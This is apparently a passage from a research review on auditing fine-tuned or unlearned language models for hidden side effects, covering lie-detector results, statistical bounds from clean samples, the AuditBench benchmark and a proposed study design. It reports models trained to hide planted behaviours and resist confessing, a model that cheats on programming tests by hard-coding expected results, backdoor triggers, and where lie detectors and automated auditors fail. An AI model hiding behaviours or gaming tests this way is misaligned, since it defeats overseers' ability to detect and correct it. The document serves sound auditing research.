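The detectors did much worse on lies of a new kind, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user states a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on the new kind. For detectors that read hidden layers, more training transcripts lowered the score on the new kind by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. When Llama had to pick an option under harmful pressure, the detector scored 0.570 with word probabilities but 0.492, about chance, with access to all the layers. Larger detectors raised scores by 0.030.

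None of the three tasks involves searching for side effects. The auditor never compares two versions of a model, and the listed resources include neither the weights nor the training data. Most importantly, the detector learns from correctly labeled examples, which an auditor looking for unknown damage doesn't have.

The fairness result should still apply to any side effect the auditor can already name. A loss of accuracy in virology is also a difference between two averages of outputs, so an auditor who suspects virology should ask for more virology questions before asking for activations. The failure on new kinds of lies probably applies to side effects too, because introspection adapters fail similarly when a model's fine-tuning differs from the kind they were trained on. It is conjecture that one hidden layer would provide most of the benefit for side effects, or that any number of queries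 could replace the original model. Still, the method would work for side effects if someone supplied modified models whose damage had already been measured.

In the fairness task, queries could replace access partly because the auditor drew them from the same distribution that Goyal and colleagues used to measure each classifier's true gap. An auditor with synthetic probes can't be sure that the two distributions match.

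### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose that an intervention has damaged a model's answers to one prompt in 1,000, and that an auditor sends 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the same population. The chance that all of them miss the damage is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

More than a third of such audits would find nothing. To turn this into a bound, the auditor asks how common the damage could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a clean sample. If $q$ is the share of damaged prompts and $n$ the number sent,

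$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20. After 1,000 clean prompts, the auditor can be 95% confident that the damage affects less than 0.3% of prompts, so it could still be up to three times as common as in the example. Lowering this bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean prompts.

This arithmetic assumes that a single bad answer is recognisable, as gibberish is. Lost accuracy is harder to spot. At the rates Kübler and colleagues measured, just rerunning a model or changing its hardware or software flips 13 to 28 answers in 1,000 between right and wrong, compared with one in 1,000 damaged by the intervention. If the scoring program detects only half of the damaged answers, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

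The prompts also have to be independent. Each statement in the lie data appears in 6 to 12 transcripts, and a sample of 3,000 transcripts includes every available training statement, roughly 300 per model. If damage affected whole statements, 3,000 clean transcripts would support a bound of about 3/300, or 1%, instead of 0.1%. Generated questions have the same problem when a program writes several from one article.

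A bigger limitation is that the bound holds only for the distribution the auditor sampled. Call that distribution $Q$ and the one that matters $P$, which might be the prompts users send or the data behind the intervention. Let $D$ be the set of prompts on which the model is damaged. A clean sample bounds $Q(D)$, the share of the auditor's own prompts that fall in $D$. To say anything about $P(D)$, the auditor needs a number $w$ such that no prompt in $D$ is more than $w$ times as common under $P$ as under $Q$. Then

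$$P(D)\le w\,Q(D)\le\frac{3w}{n}.$$

Suppose one user prompt in 1,000 is about viruses, and the model now fails on all of those. A language model writes general test questions for the audit, and one in 100,000 is about viruses. An auditor who sends 3,000 of these questions has a 97% chance of seeing no failure. The auditor can then correctly bound the failure rate on the test questions at 0.1%, but because $w$ is 100, the bound on user prompts is 10%. If the generator never wrote about viruses, $w$ would be infinite and there would be no bound.

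An auditor with synthetic probes doesn't know $w$, because finding it would require knowing both what real prompts look like and where the damage is. Sending more probes doesn't help. For example, if the generator avoids viruses, the auditor learns as little about virology from a million questions as from a thousand.

Sampling each subject separately helps. With 300 clean prompts in each of MMLU's 57 subjects, or 17,100 in all, the auditor gets a bound of 1% for any one subject chosen beforehand. For 95% confidence in all 57 bounds at once, each bound must rise to about 2.3%. The same problem remains within each subject, since the virology prompts, for example, might all be in English or all multiple choice.

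Real held-out data can have the same problem. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) criticizes standard benchmarks for testing what a model has retained on material far from what it was meant to forget. A held-out audit is better than a synthetic one only if the auditor chooses examples close to the forgotten material.

### From planted behaviours to accidental ones

An audit also depends on whoever interprets the results. *AuditBench*, the benchmark of planted behaviours by Sheshadri and colleagues, measures this with an automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. The investigator chats with a model and uses one extra tool before making ten guesses. It ran 16 times for every model and tool.

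The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. Three sampling tools also let it write the opening of the audited model's answer, have that model write the user's side of the conversation, or have that model continue raw text. When the investigator operated these tools itself, its success rate stayed at about 35%. When a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time for the same tools, the rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Because the sampling techniques were the same, the gain came from using them more broadly and skillfully.

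Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped less. On the easiest group of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. A tool that steered models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3% overall, because the steered models produced confessions to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed those leads.

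Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The investigator never used raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. In other runs, the investigator had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The model's internal features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Some tools did help. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, access to internal features raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16.

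The same difficulty would presumably arise with a word list from Diff Mining or a set of MNEME features, although none of the tools in the main comparison used the original model. Haiku 4.5 is also a small and fairly old model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as investigators improve.

The benchmark gives little reason to expect that success on planted behaviours predicts success on accidental ones. Even among planted behaviours, success with one training method doesn't carry over to another. Averaged over the tools, the investigator identified 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models, which learned them from synthetic documents, but only 22.2% in the hardest group, which learned the same behaviours from example conversations and was then trained more heavily against confessing. An accidental change may leave a fainter trace than either kind of planting, but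 nobody has trained the model to conceal it, and it isn't clear which difference matters more.

Sheshadri and colleagues also introduced a fault by accident, which is more informative than the behaviours they planted. Because of a bug in one set of training data, an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. Some models learned to finish an answer and then keep writing as the user. A language model scanned 11,060 transcripts from the investigations for anything other than the planted behaviour, and a classifier then found invented user messages in 20.3% of them. In the worst-affected model, 66.3% of responses to a set of test prompts had the fault. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained, the rate was 0.6%, all false positives.

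The side effect was visible in ordinary text and appeared in a fifth of the transcripts, but it still took a deliberate scan to find it. Most of the scan's flags were other oddities that appeared in under 1% of about 17,000 further samples, so the researchers attributed them to chance.

After the fix, the researchers compared three of the retrained models with the original. On four tests of following instructions, the models kept 95.4% of the original's performance on average. The researchers also used model diffing, with methods from Kempf and colleagues and from Minder and colleagues, and found problems that an average score on instruction tests would not have shown. The models sometimes went off on tangents, put inappropriate content into unrelated answers, or invented facts that they couldn't know, such as their own number of weights.

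They describe diffing only on the corrected models. The faulty ones would have been a better test because they had a side effect that nobody planted, with a known cause and a measured frequency.

### The study that would settle it

A search found no study that runs both several data-free methods and a held-out audit on the same modified models, though one may exist. Three studies come close. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same models, but scored them on planted words. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* measured collateral damage from 12 unlearning methods on four models, using separate sets of adjacent and generic text. It sorts each update into one of four types, from no effect to general destruction, but needs the forget and retain data. The check by Sheshadri and colleagues covers three models and has no independent measure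 of the true damage.

A decisive study would start from a model with public training data, such as OLMo. Before any intervention, the researchers would set aside real examples at several distances from each target and remove near-copies. They would then fine-tune, unlearn and edit many copies of the model as developers do for ordinary purposes, without planting anything. Where they had enough compute, they would also retrain without the forget set, as *Forgetting Has Neighbors* does.

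Controls for these audits would include identical copies, independent refits and routine updates. Matched controls, which are models trained on the same prompts but with normal answers, also matter. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested a method that looks for a backdoor's secret trigger by finding which inputs the changed weights respond to. It ranked the trigger first or second for some of the backdoored models, but just as high for the matched controls, so it had found what the training data contained and not what the model would do.

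Separate teams would then audit every model, controls included, without knowing which was which. Each team would use one data-free method with a fixed budget and submit a ranked list of suspected losses and changes before seeing any held-out results. All the teams would need the same kind of investigator, because otherwise the results would partly reflect the tool-to-agent gap.

The study would score each method on the share of real damage it found, broken down by severity and rarity, and on the number of claims it made about the controls. The held-out set has gaps too, so claims it doesn't confirm would need fresh tests before being counted as false alarms. Comparing a method that finds 60% of damaged subjects with one that finds 75%, with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 150 independent damaged subjects per method. Subjects damaged in the same model aren't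 independent, so the study would need dozens of modified models. If the models had seven or eight billion weights, a university group could afford the study, apart from the retraining.

### What an auditor may state

A positive finding can be valid wherever the test questions came from. If the modified Zephyr scores 30 points lower than the original on a set of virology questions, it has become worse at those questions, even if they are synthetic. The auditor should confirm the drop on fresh questions, correct for the other tests they tried, and identify both versions exactly. To attribute the drop to the intervention, the auditor also has to rule out other changes between the two versions, such as compression.

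Finding a loss in an audit doesn't establish how often users will encounter it, because that depends on what they ask. Auditors still need a written statement of what was meant to be removed before they can call the loss unintended. To attribute the loss to the removal procedure, they also need a model retrained without the removed data, or a close approximation of one.

A positive result from inside the model supports only a limited conclusion. If the strongest changes in the weights concern viruses, the auditor can report that the intervention affected how the model processes text about viruses, but not that the model answers questions about them less well. A model's self-report of a change is likewise only a reason to investigate further.

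An auditor who finds no failures can state a bound and its conditions: "None of the answers to 3,000 independent prompts from this source failed when scored this way, so we are 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 prompts from this source would produce a failure." Under certain assumptions, the sequential test of Richter and colleagues would eventually detect any shift larger than the tolerance, given enough samples. But if a run stops without an alarm, the auditor can't conclude that the shift is within the tolerance.

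For methods without such a bound, a null result is only as strong as the evidence that the method would have found damage if there were any. An auditor who has the original model's weights could test this by making a damaged copy, for instance by unlearning a small topic, and running the same audit on it. If the audit misses that loss, its null result on the developer's model is very weak evidence that the model is undamaged. Detecting the loss makes the null result somewhat stronger, though real damage may be harder to find than damage the auditor made.

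Auditors should claim to have found no side effects only if they also report the sample size, the source of the prompts and the smallest loss the audit has been shown to detect. They should list the subjects, languages and formats that the prompts left out, since the finding doesn't cover them.
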